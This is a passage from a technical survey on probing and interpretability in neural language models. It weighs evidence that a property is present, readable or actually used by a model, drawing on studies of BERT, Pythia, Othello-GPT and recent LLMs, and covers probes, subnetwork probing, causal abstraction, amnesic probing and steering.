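However, a head may read less than it could. Pimentel and colleagues put the weights from BERT's own heads into the tree formula, and no head produced anything that strongly resembled a syntax tree. They leave open whether BERT uses syntax in its attention weights, since several heads might each use part of the tree.

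The principle also leaves the researcher to decide how much of the network counts as the reader, and the architecture determines the probe family only after that decision. One head can compute only a narrow range of functions, but layer 7's vectors eventually pass through many heads and MLPs. A probe with the same architecture as all the remaining layers, but freely trained weights, could compute so much that its result would approach information content.

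### Searching the model's own weights

The attentional probe learns its weights from the treebank, so it may do something that no head in the model has learned to do. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, instead look for a reader among the model's existing weights. Their method, *subnetwork probing*, deletes some of BERT's weights and leaves the rest unchanged, so that what remains performs a task such as part-of-speech tagging. The only new weights are in a classifier that turns the final vectors into labels.

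A *mask* multiplies a weight by 1 to keep it or by 0 to delete it. Gradient descent works by small adjustments, so it cannot learn such a choice directly. During training, each mask is therefore a random number between 0 and 1, and training shifts its distribution. The objective is to minimise

task loss + λ × (expected share of weights kept),

where a larger λ leads to more deletions. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), which applies the method to the way transformers handle new combinations of familiar parts, then uses a threshold to set each mask to exactly 0 or 1.

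Cao and colleagues compared subnetworks with an MLP probe on trained BERT and on two randomised versions of it. One version kept the trained word vectors and randomised the layers above them, and the other randomised everything. The table gives scores in per cent, using each task's standard measure.

| Task and probe | Trained BERT | Random layers | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
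| Part of speech, MLP | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Dependency parsing, subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Dependency parsing, MLP | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Named entities, subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Named entities, MLP | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that their subnetwork probe is better at finding what a model has learned and worse at learning a task by itself. The results support the first claim on all three tasks, but they clearly support the second only for named entities on the fully random network. For part of speech, the subnetwork did slightly better than the MLP on both random networks. Still, the gap between the trained network and each random one was always wider with subnetworks, by 0.8 to 25.6 points.

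Specifying a subnetwork also takes very little information. With a single mask for each of BERT's 72 weight matrices, 72 bits were enough for high scores on part of speech and parsing, whereas the MLP's scores fell sharply when it had fewer than about 20,000 bits. These counts exclude the classifier on top, which both methods train and which has over 12,000 weights for part of speech.

The surviving weights also suggest which layers of BERT handle each task. Those for part of speech were mostly in lower layers, those for dependencies were higher, and those for named entities were higher still. In the network with random layers, the surviving weights were spread evenly across the layers.

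But BERT never runs with these weights deleted, so a subnetwork that tags parts of speech shows only that BERT's weights contain a usable tagger. The full network may compute something else. Choosing which weights to delete is also a form of learning, as the 87.5% score with random layers illustrates, although the trained word vectors account for much of it.

### Present, readable and used

A model *uses* a property if changing how a representation encodes the property, with everything else held fixed, changes the model's output in the matching way. For example, a model that uses grammatical number should switch from "is" to "are" when a researcher changes the encoded subject from singular to plural. This gives three conditions that are easy to confuse:

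- The property is *present* if the representation has some information content about it, so that I(Y;R) > 0.
- It is *readable* if the next component could extract it with some setting of its weights. In other words, the usable information is above zero when the probe family is everything the component could compute.
- It is *used* if the model, with the weights it actually has, meets the definition above.

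Probes can establish that a property is present or readable. Showing that a model uses it requires changing something inside the model.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), draws a similar distinction. Philosophers of cognitive science usually say that an internal state represents something only if saying so helps explain what the system does, which is a stronger claim than calling a vector a representation. Harding takes three criteria from their work: the activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

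Harding's information criterion requires a probe that predicts the property well on new examples. To test whether the network uses the information, she splits it at the representation and considers probes that could plausibly stand in for the later layers. An *ablate* intervention changes the representation so that all of these probes predict the property with less certainty, while probes for every other property give nearly the same predictions. The network uses the information if this intervention makes its output worse "in an expected way".

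That last clause excludes many accidental effects. Suppose a model completes "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If an intervention on number changes these to 50% each, the model was using number to choose the verb. If the model instead switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1% of the time, it still distinguishes singular from plural, so the intervention has probably disturbed something else, such as tense.

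The misrepresentation criterion is meant to explain errors. BERT might reject "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it has encoded *waltzes* as a verb. If so, correcting the encoded part of speech should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts conditions close to Harding's first two but omits this one, arguing that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself.

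#### A neuron that nothing reads

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a thought experiment in which a property is present and readable but not used. They add one neuron to a middle layer of a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The neuron's value is +1 if the subject is feminine and −1 if it is masculine. It has no outgoing weights, so the model's outputs stay exactly the same.

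If the two genders are equally common, the neuron holds 1 bit of information about gender, and a linear probe can recover all of it. The next layer could read the neuron too if it had a nonzero weight on it, but its weight is zero, so changing the neuron's value never changes the output. The model may still use gender to choose between "he" and "she", but only through other neurons.

Whether this neuron counts as readable depends on what the researcher holds fixed about the reader. The architectural bottleneck principle fixes the architecture and lets the weights vary, so the neuron is readable. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across neuroscience, philosophy and computer science, applies a stricter standard. If a state in one brain area cannot influence another area, that other area cannot use it, however convenient its format. By this standard, a neuron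 with no outgoing weights is not even usable.

### Why not intervene and drop the probe?

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* notes that causal methods became popular partly because researchers hoped to escape the limits of probing. These methods change a model's representations and observe its behaviour, which may seem a simpler way to find out what the model uses than training a probe.

An intervention still needs a map between activations and concepts. To change a subject from singular to plural inside BERT, a researcher has to know which change to a 768-number activation vector does only that. The researcher could instead copy in the whole vector from a sentence that differs only in grammatical number, but Harding points out that such pairs are easy to find only in simple cases, and that the method assumes the model encoded the second sentence correctly. Her own definition doesn't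 avoid the problem either, because it depends on which probes count as stand-ins for the later layers. She provisionally suggests that these probes be linear and as small as possible. If the later layers read a property nonlinearly, an intervention that changes only the output of linear probes may leave the property intact, in which case the researcher will wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

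#### Testing a network against an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* explicitly maps an algorithm's variables to parts of the network. A researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might implement, then checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

Take the task of deciding, for four objects, whether the first two match if and only if the last two match. One possible algorithm first stores whether the left pair matches, then compares this with the right pair. To test it, the researcher needs an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns a representation into an equal number of new coordinates, some of which should hold the stored variable. The test has four steps:

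1. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and apply the map to both representations.
2. Replace the base's coordinates for the variable with the source's.
3. Apply the map in reverse and run the rest of the network on the result.
4. Check whether the output matches the algorithm's output when its variable is swapped in the same way.

For example, if both pairs match in the base but the left pair differs in the source, the swap should change the answer from yes to no. The share of swaps that give the right answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Researchers usually train the map to maximize this accuracy, then measure it on new inputs.

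#### Why unrestricted maps always succeed

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex, every algorithm that solves the network's task fits the network perfectly. The proof requires that the set of possible inputs is countable, that the network solves the task, and that different inputs have different representations in every layer. Every layer must also be able to lead to every possible output, and the network must have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

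The map can succeed by carrying out the algorithm itself. Since each representation identifies its input, the map can compute the value of the algorithm's variable for that input and store it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the reversed map only has to produce some representation from which the later layers give the algorithm's answer, and the assumptions guarantee that one exists. Success then reveals almost nothing about how the network solves the task, which is also the weakness of unrestricted probes.

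#### The experiments

The paper first tested the matching task on a three-layer MLP with 16 units per layer. With linear maps, accuracy for the left-pair algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the variable was in the earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variable was. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

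One algorithm's accuracy stayed near 50% with every map. This algorithm copies the first object and computes the answer from there. The paper's further experiments suggest that the maps were too small, since the network did seem to encode the object's identity. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and training may not find it.

A second experiment used the Pythia language models, with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA, and uses that to choose the answer. Of the four model sizes tested, only the two larger ones, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learn this task. Nonlinear maps could still align the algorithm with all four, and the alignment was perfect when the models had random weights.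 The theorem does not guarantee this last result, because the random networks do not solve the task.

In the 410-million-parameter model, the ability appeared after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map had nearly perfect accuracy before training began and throughout it. Simpler nonlinear maps reached perfect accuracy only later in training, while the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

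#### How complex may the map be?

The linear map seems more informative here, because its accuracy was low when the model could not do the task and high when it could. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* acknowledges this intuition but finds no formal justification for it, and notes that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model. Researchers therefore have to choose how complex a map to allow, as they do with probes, because too simple a map may miss what the network does and too complex a map may perform the task itself. The paper points to remedies from the probing debate, including control tasks, Pareto curves and description length, but says that debate was never resolved.

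Testing maps on new kinds of input can narrow the choice. The nonlinear maps for Pythia worked on new sentences but failed when those sentences used names that were not in the training data. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make generalisation central to their answer. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the map is contrived, because the map gives control over the network's output. But they argue that such a map rarely explains much, since a good explanation should predict what the system will do in new situations. For example, if a child uses the proposed algorithm to compare pairs of shapes and faces, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows.

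Geiger and colleagues add that even multi-layer reversible networks could not learn the maps that the theorem guarantees exist. In the matching task, the networks failed only for the algorithm that copies the first object. The researchers expect the right restriction on maps to vary with the kind of system and the task.

Restricting maps to linear ones does not fully solve the problem either. Sutter and colleagues return to the neuron that encodes gender but has no outgoing weights. Suppose another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can define a coordinate halfway between the neuron's direction and the verb direction. Swapping that coordinate between a sentence about a man and one about a woman also moves the representation along the verb direction, which changes the verb from "is" to "are". The test then wrongly suggests that the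 model uses the subject's gender to choose the verb's number.

They call this a *parasite feature*, and found the gender example in Pythia 1B without adding a neuron. Each of their maps was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates, and the effect held on new test sentences.

Sutter and colleagues found a more plausible case in Llama 3.1 8B, where the proposed variable was the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Swapping in the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, and the learned map produced changes of this kind. But deleting the two coordinates involved only lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. They treat this as strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on those coordinates, but not as conclusive evidence, because networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

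The gender intervention does not meet the definition of use because it also changes the encoding of verb number, when everything except gender should stay fixed. To detect this, a researcher needs another probe or map for verb number, and has to decide how complex to let it be.

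## Whether ease of extraction predicts what a model uses

Interventions take a lot of work and depend on probes or maps of their own, so it would help if we could infer from a probe's result what a model uses. Ease of extraction predicts fairly well which properties a model will come to rely on when developers train it further, but it predicts much less well which properties a model with fixed weights uses now.

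### What a model learns to use

After fine-tuning to predict whether one sentence implies another, BERT tends to predict that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. Relying on this overlap gave the right answer for 90% of the training pairs with overlapping words. But a better rule seemed available, since probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why a model would use the worse rule when its representations support both.

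Lovering and colleagues call a property a *target feature* if it always determines the correct label, and a *spurious feature* if it often appears alongside the target but doesn't determine the label. An example with the spurious feature but not the target has the opposite label, so it is counter-evidence against relying on the spurious feature. They expected models to need less counter-evidence when the target is easier to extract. They used the online code to compute each feature's description length, then divided the spurious feature's length by the target's. A high ratio means the target is comparatively easy to extract.

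Lovering and colleagues first trained a small network on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. They started with half the sequences containing both features and half containing neither, then replaced up to 50% of them with counterexamples.

| Target feature | Description length (kilobits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
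| It begins with the same number twice | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Any number appears twice in a row | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| The first and last numbers match | 397.64 | 0.001 |

The last two code lengths exceed the roughly 200 kilobits needed to send 200,000 yes-or-no labels without any model. Classifiers trained on the small early blocks overfitted, and their confident mistakes made the code longer. When the target was whether a 1 was present, the network made no errors once 0.1% of its training data were counterexamples. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network still failed when counterexamples made up a large share of its training data.

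Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned language models to judge whether English sentences were grammatical. They generated 20 datasets from three grammatical phenomena, pairing each phenomenon with several spurious features such as sentence length or tense. One phenomenon concerns words like "ever", which need a negative context. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical and contains a negation word. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is ungrammatical even though it contains one, because the negation is in the wrong place, so a negation word alone isn't enough to make a sentence with "ever" grammatical.

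For each dataset, they found the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model performed nearly perfectly. The rank correlation between this share and the ratio of description lengths was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. The correlation is negative because easier targets need fewer counterexamples. In most cases the ratio predicted the models' behaviour better than the description length of either feature alone. When the target was easier to extract than the other feature, models learned the right rule even without counterexamples.

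The differences between models matter less than the overall pattern. A web page by Lovering and colleagues uses a different outcome, the model's average score on the test data, for which a positive correlation is expected. The correlation is 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5, the lowest of the four models.

Lovering and colleagues caution that they have not shown the relationship to be causal. For example, being common in the pretraining text might make a feature both easier to extract and more likely to be used after fine-tuning. The 20 datasets also come from only three phenomena, so they are not fully independent.

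More seriously, they computed description length without freezing the model. The whole network could change during training, so the result measures how easily the network can learn a feature, which is closer to fine-tuning than to probing. With the English sentences, they estimated the target's description length by training a classifier to separate sentences with both features from sentences with only the spurious one. The model learns this same distinction from counterexamples during fine-tuning, so some correlation is unsurprising. A probe on the frozen model might predict the outcome less well.

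#### When a model switches features

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict how much data a network needs before it changes from one feature to another. They propose that training favours whichever rule gives the shortest total description of the labels. Leaving out the part that is the same for every rule, the total for N examples is

total cost = model cost + N × excess data cost.

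The *model cost* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. The *excess data cost* is the number of extra bits needed per label because the rule's predictions are worse than the best possible ones.

Suppose a crude rule costs 100 bits and wastes 0.3 bits per example, while an exact rule costs 1,000 bits and wastes none. With 1,000 examples, the crude rule's total is 100 + 300 = 400 bits, so it is the cheaper one. With 10,000 examples its total is 3,100 bits, and the exact rule wins. The totals are equal when

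100 + 0.3N = 1,000, which gives N = 3,000.

This formula includes both quantities in the probing debate. Model cost measures ease of extraction, and Marty and colleagues estimate it in nearly the same way as excess description length. The excess data cost depends on information content. If a rule uses one feature as well as possible, its excess data cost is the information about the label that the rest of the input would have added. Ease therefore matters more than information when data is scarce, and less when data is plentiful.

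Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to decide whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5. Each image contained three cues. The digit's shape determined the answer, apart from some added noise. Its colour was simple to learn but less reliable. A watermark at the edge of the image could be highly predictive, but only for a network that had memorised a bank of patterns.

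To estimate how hard it is to rely on one cue, they trained networks on images with the other cues shuffled. They then trained new networks on datasets of different sizes, with all the cues intact. To find out which cue a network relied on, they shuffled one cue at a time in the test images and measured the loss of accuracy, which is a causal test, unlike probing.

As the training data grew, the networks switched from colour to shape in one set of experiments and from shape to the watermark in another. The predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. The switch to shape came earlier when colour was less reliable, and the switch to the watermark came later when the bank of watermarks was larger. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks changed gradually. The watermark result means that more data can make a network less robust, since the watermark patterns may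 not carry over to new settings.

These networks started from random weights, so their model costs measure how easily they could learn a cue from pixels. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining lowers the model cost of some features before fine-tuning begins. That would fit Lovering and colleagues' results, but the digit experiment does not test it.

To show that ease of extraction affects which features a model uses, researchers would have to change it and then fine-tune the model. Lovering and colleagues suggest doing this with an extra stage of training on a related task, such as training BERT on parsing, which might make its syntactic features easier to extract. A second copy of BERT would get the same amount of training on an unrelated task. Researchers would measure description length in both copies with the weights frozen, then fine-tune them on identical data and compare how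 many counterexamples each needs. If description length were shorter in the first copy but both needed the same number of counterexamples, ease of extraction from the frozen representation would not drive the model's choice of features.

### What a fixed model uses now

A probe can extract a property that was no use to the network in its training task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. In a second version every subject was singular, and in a third every object was. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of ordinary data.

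Probes did almost equally well whether or not the property had been useful in training. With one of the networks, a probe for tense was 82.8% accurate when tense had been useless in training and 82.9% accurate after training on ordinary data, compared with 50% for guessing. For the subject's number (singular or plural), the accuracies were 78.8% and 79.5%.

Much of this information came from the word vectors, which other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors and trained on the full ordinary dataset, accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, restricting the training data to one tense made little difference.

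They also tried an artificial task in which a network compared the first letters of two strings of *a*s and *b*s. They inserted a *c* at a random later position in half of the strings. Although the *c* had nothing to do with the task, a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe did worse on networks with smaller representations, so a network with spare capacity may keep information it doesn't need.

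High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a property matters to the task. But a network can use a property that the task doesn't require. For example, a network trained only on past-tense sentences might still respond differently to a present-tense one, and finding out would require an intervention.

#### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from BERT's representations. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this on what was left until no linear classifier could do meaningfully better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction step and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Before any removal, it was right 94%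 of the time. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Property | Most common label | Probe | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
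| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The mismatch is clearest for phrase boundaries, which a linear probe could read with 83% to 85% accuracy, even though removing them did not harm word prediction. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was less than 0.1 in absolute value (p = 0.87). Elazar and colleagues conclude that one cannot infer a property's importance to the task from how well a probe can read it.

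The lack of a significant correlation is less convincing than the phrase-boundary result. With only six properties, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Raw accuracy is also a poor measure of ease, because a probe for named entities would be right 86% of the time if it always gave the most common label. Ranking the properties by how much the probe improves on each property's most-common-label baseline raises the correlation to 0.77, which is still not significant.

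But this higher figure isn't reliable either, because the damage exactly tracks the number of directions removed. Removing dependency labels took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in a BERT vector, and almost everything else in the vector went with them. Elazar and colleagues anticipated this objection, so they also removed equal numbers of random directions. In another check, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered almost completely for most properties, but only to 74% for dependency labels.

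Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties with more precise methods. *Mean projection* removes one direction per label, from the average vector of all the other labels to the average vector of that label. *LEACE*, a related method, is proven to remove all linearly readable information. Each cell in the table gives word-prediction accuracy after removing the property, followed by accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

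| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal lowered accuracy more than targeted removal did for two of the three properties, so the drop in accuracy was not evidence that BERT uses them. With the newer methods, random removal had almost no effect, while targeted removal still lowered accuracy. BERT does seem to use dependency labels and parts of speech to predict words, but much less than Elazar and colleagues found. Removing dependency labels with the newer methods lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points, compared with the 87 points they measured.

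Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to retest phrase boundaries. Collateral damage cannot explain that result, though, because removing phrase boundaries did not lower accuracy. A more relevant concern is that the result may not apply widely, since BERT could see the words it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random directions. Phrase boundaries also mattered more when they were removed from the middle layers. The original result therefore shows that BERT's last step does not use phrase boundaries when the words are visible, but the rest of the network may well use them.

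INLP can also remove too little, because it deletes only what a linear classifier can find. After Elazar and colleagues removed a property from one layer, probes could sometimes recover it better from later layers. A null result is therefore stronger evidence at the last step, where only a linear map remains, than in the middle of the network.

#### Used but hard to read

The board game Othello gives the best-known example of a network using information that linear probes had trouble reading. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) studies a small version of GPT trained only to produce legal moves from lists of earlier moves. A nonlinear probe could reconstruct the board from the network's representations with high accuracy, while linear probes did poorly. Changing the encoded board could change the network's moves to match, which suggests that the network used it.

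A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes could read the board when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty". The earlier probes had tried to predict whether each disc was black or white, but the network records whether it belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc is black if it is the mover's and black is to move, or if it is the opponent's and white is to move. Colour therefore depends on ownership and turn only in combination, as in the exclusive-or code (b), so a linear probe can't compute it. Adding simple vectors to the representation also controlled the network's moves.

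The linear probes had failed because the researchers trained them to predict colour rather than ownership, which was easy to extract. The poor score for colour was therefore not evidence that the network did not use the board state. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, have since found that seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, also learn the layout of the board from lists of moves.

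Relabelling does not help with every code. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) examines gated recurrent units (GRUs) trained to memorise a sequence and repeat it. GRUs are an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps what it has read in a single vector. The smallest GRUs distinguished the positions in the sequence by magnitude instead of direction, in what the paper calls an "onion" representation.

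For example, a network might store a sequence by adding the first token's vector at full size, the second at a tenth of the size and the third at a hundredth. Reading the third token requires identifying the first two and subtracting their vectors. A linear probe cannot do this, because every direction mixes contributions from several tokens. Yet the network must be using this code, since it has no other record of the sequence it repeats.

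The paper found only onion codes in networks with 48 or 64 hidden units. Networks with 128 or more stored each position in its own linear subspace, which a linear probe can read. Hard-to-read codes may therefore arise mainly when a network is short of space, but one task isn't enough evidence to assume that large language models don't have them.

#### Recent language models

Even if a model uses a property, the direction that best reads it may be a poor one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared probing and steering directions in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. *Steering* adds a vector to a representation to change the model's behaviour. A common choice of vector is the *mean difference*, the average representation of examples with the property minus the average of those without it. The best probe also accounts for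 how much the representations vary within each group.

The best probe's direction can differ from the direction in which the property changes the activations. Suppose one coordinate holds the property plus some noise, and a second holds only the same noise. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the property exactly, so the best probe gives them equal and opposite weights, even though the property affects only the first. If later layers read the first coordinate, a push along the probe's direction changes that coordinate only 71% as much as a push of the same size along the coordinate itself, and it also changes the second coordinate.

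Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between the best probe and the mean difference, at strengths that had equal side effects on unrelated text. The best probe's direction steered the models only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference for truthfulness, but about equally well for sentiment. Across different layers, the best steering direction lay closer to the mean difference than to the best probe in 59 of 60 cases. The models evidently responded to both properties, so the mismatch concerns how to change a property rather than whether the model uses it.

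Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke down a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B into smaller features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few learned directions. Deleting features that ranked highly both for the probe and for the model's own answer changed between 13% and 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Deleting features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%. On held-out data, the figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%. Features that ranked highly only for the probe had several times the effect of random ones, so probe weights carried some information about what the model used, though this is one task on one model.

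Probe accuracy is also an unreliable guide to which layer matters. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images, a probe was perfect at all 32 layers, so its accuracy couldn't single out layer 5, where interventions had their largest effect. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports the correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and the benefit of steering there in speech models. For gender in Whisper, the correlation was 0.004. For age in HuBERT, it was 0.64, and the best layers for probing and steering were next to each other.

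*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that steering emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni at the best layer for probing worked no better than a random direction, while steering in the middle and later layers was about 26 times stronger. But the stronger intervention changed several layers at once, which makes the contrast look larger than it is. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering with a probe's weights at one layer had an effect there that faded within a few layers, perhaps because the model corrected the change. When the same intervention covered a range of layers, the effect reached the output. A failed intervention at a single layer is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a property.

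A single network can use information that a probe can barely read, and can also contain readable information that it doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the vectors at the objects' positions changed the answer, even though a probe could barely read the count from any one of them. This makes sense if each vector contributes to the total without containing it. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the same positions, but changing them had no effect. By then the count had reached the separate vector that the model uses to answer.

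#### When a probe does better than the model

Some studies compare a probe's answers with the model's instead of intervening on the model. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the cases where the model had chosen a wrong one, 37 times the rate expected by chance. The paper treats this as evidence that the information was present but the model did not use it.

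*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) explains that a model's output scores can contain information that its choices don't reflect. Suppose the right answer is equally often A or B. The model always gives A a score of 0, and gives B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when it is wrong. It therefore always chooses A, even though B's score reveals the right answer perfectly. The model may be using the information, but too weakly to change its choice. A fair test would train one decoder on the final representation and another on the scores, using the same cases, and compare their losses.

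Comparing whole probability distributions avoids part of this problem. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) does this for sequences generated by known random processes, so the true probabilities are available. For most combinations of model and process, a trained linear readout of the model's activations came closer to those probabilities than the model's output did.

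*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between what a probe can extract and what a model uses can close with training. After 512 steps, about 0.4% of the way through the training of Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. The model was still at chance when choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are". It had encoded the subject's number before its output weights could express it. Later in training, the model's output caught up with the probe on several tasks.

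He and colleagues also trained four small models, three of which differed only in how fast the output weights learned. The faster these weights learned, the sooner the model's predictions caught up with what a probe could read. A property that is easy to extract may therefore have no effect on the model's choices at one point in training but affect them later. This helps explain why ease of extraction is a better predictor of later use than of current use.

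#### What would settle it for a fixed model

The existing comparisons cover too few properties, and many of them test use with interventions that remove too much or fade too soon. A better experiment would take one model and several dozen properties, and measure two things for each:

1. How easy the property is to extract from the frozen representations, using more than one probe family and dataset size.
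2. How far the output changes in the matching way when the researcher switches the encoded value, for example from singular to plural. The researcher would check that other properties stay the same, compare the result with random changes of equal size, and repeat the intervention across a range of layers.

With forty properties, a rank correlation would have to reach only about 0.31 to be significant, compared with 0.89 for six. The non-linear representation dilemma would remain, because the researcher has to limit the complexity of the map that switches the value. It would therefore make sense to start with networks whose workings are known because their weights were set by hand, including some with exclusive-or and onion codes. If an intervention can't identify which properties those networks use, there is little reason to trust it on a language model.

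## Which claims each quantity supports

A probe's score alone supports some claims about a network, but others need further tests. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts claims using Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which distinguishes observing that two things are associated, changing one to see its effect on the other, and working out what would have happened otherwise. A probe's score is evidence of an association, but the paper finds that researchers often report such evidence in causal language. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) argues that a study's goal should determine how expressive the probe is, and that only some goals concern the mechanism inside the network.

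The table matches seven common claims to the quantity that each one needs.

| Claim | Quantity | Controls and tests | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property is present | Any lower bound on information content above zero | New test data, a classifier that sees only surface features | The probe reads a correlated property |
| The property is absent | An upper bound on information content | A proof from how the representation is built | Treating a failed probe as proof |
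| Layer A makes it more accessible than layer B | Usable information or description length | The same probe family on both layers, several dataset sizes | Generalising from one probe and one dataset size |
| The network computed it | Gain in usable information over the input | The embedding layer, an untrained copy, conditional probing | Crediting the network with what the words already reveal |
| The model uses it | Change in output when the encoded value changes | Interventions, compared with random changes of equal size | Inferring use from accuracy |
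| The model would learn to use it | Description length relative to rival features | Fine-tuning with different shares of counterexamples | Overlooking an easier rival |
| A monitor can read it reliably | Error rates at a fixed threshold | Data unlike the training data, new versions of the model | Testing only on familiar data |

### Present or absent

The presence of information about a property is the easiest claim to support. If a probe beats guessing on new examples, the representation contains some of that information, however complex the probe is and however much it memorised. The examples do have to be new. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 of 1,272 MLP probes trained on language models fitted their training data almost perfectly, but 426 of those 591 failed almost completely on test data. The paper uses this result to argue for Hewitt and Liang's control task, but an ordinary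 test set was enough to expose the failures.

Even a true claim that a representation contains information about a property can mislead, because the probe may rely on something correlated with the property, such as a word's identity instead of its grammatical category. To separate such properties, *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reconstructs the representation from a set of them, which allows researchers to compare their contributions.

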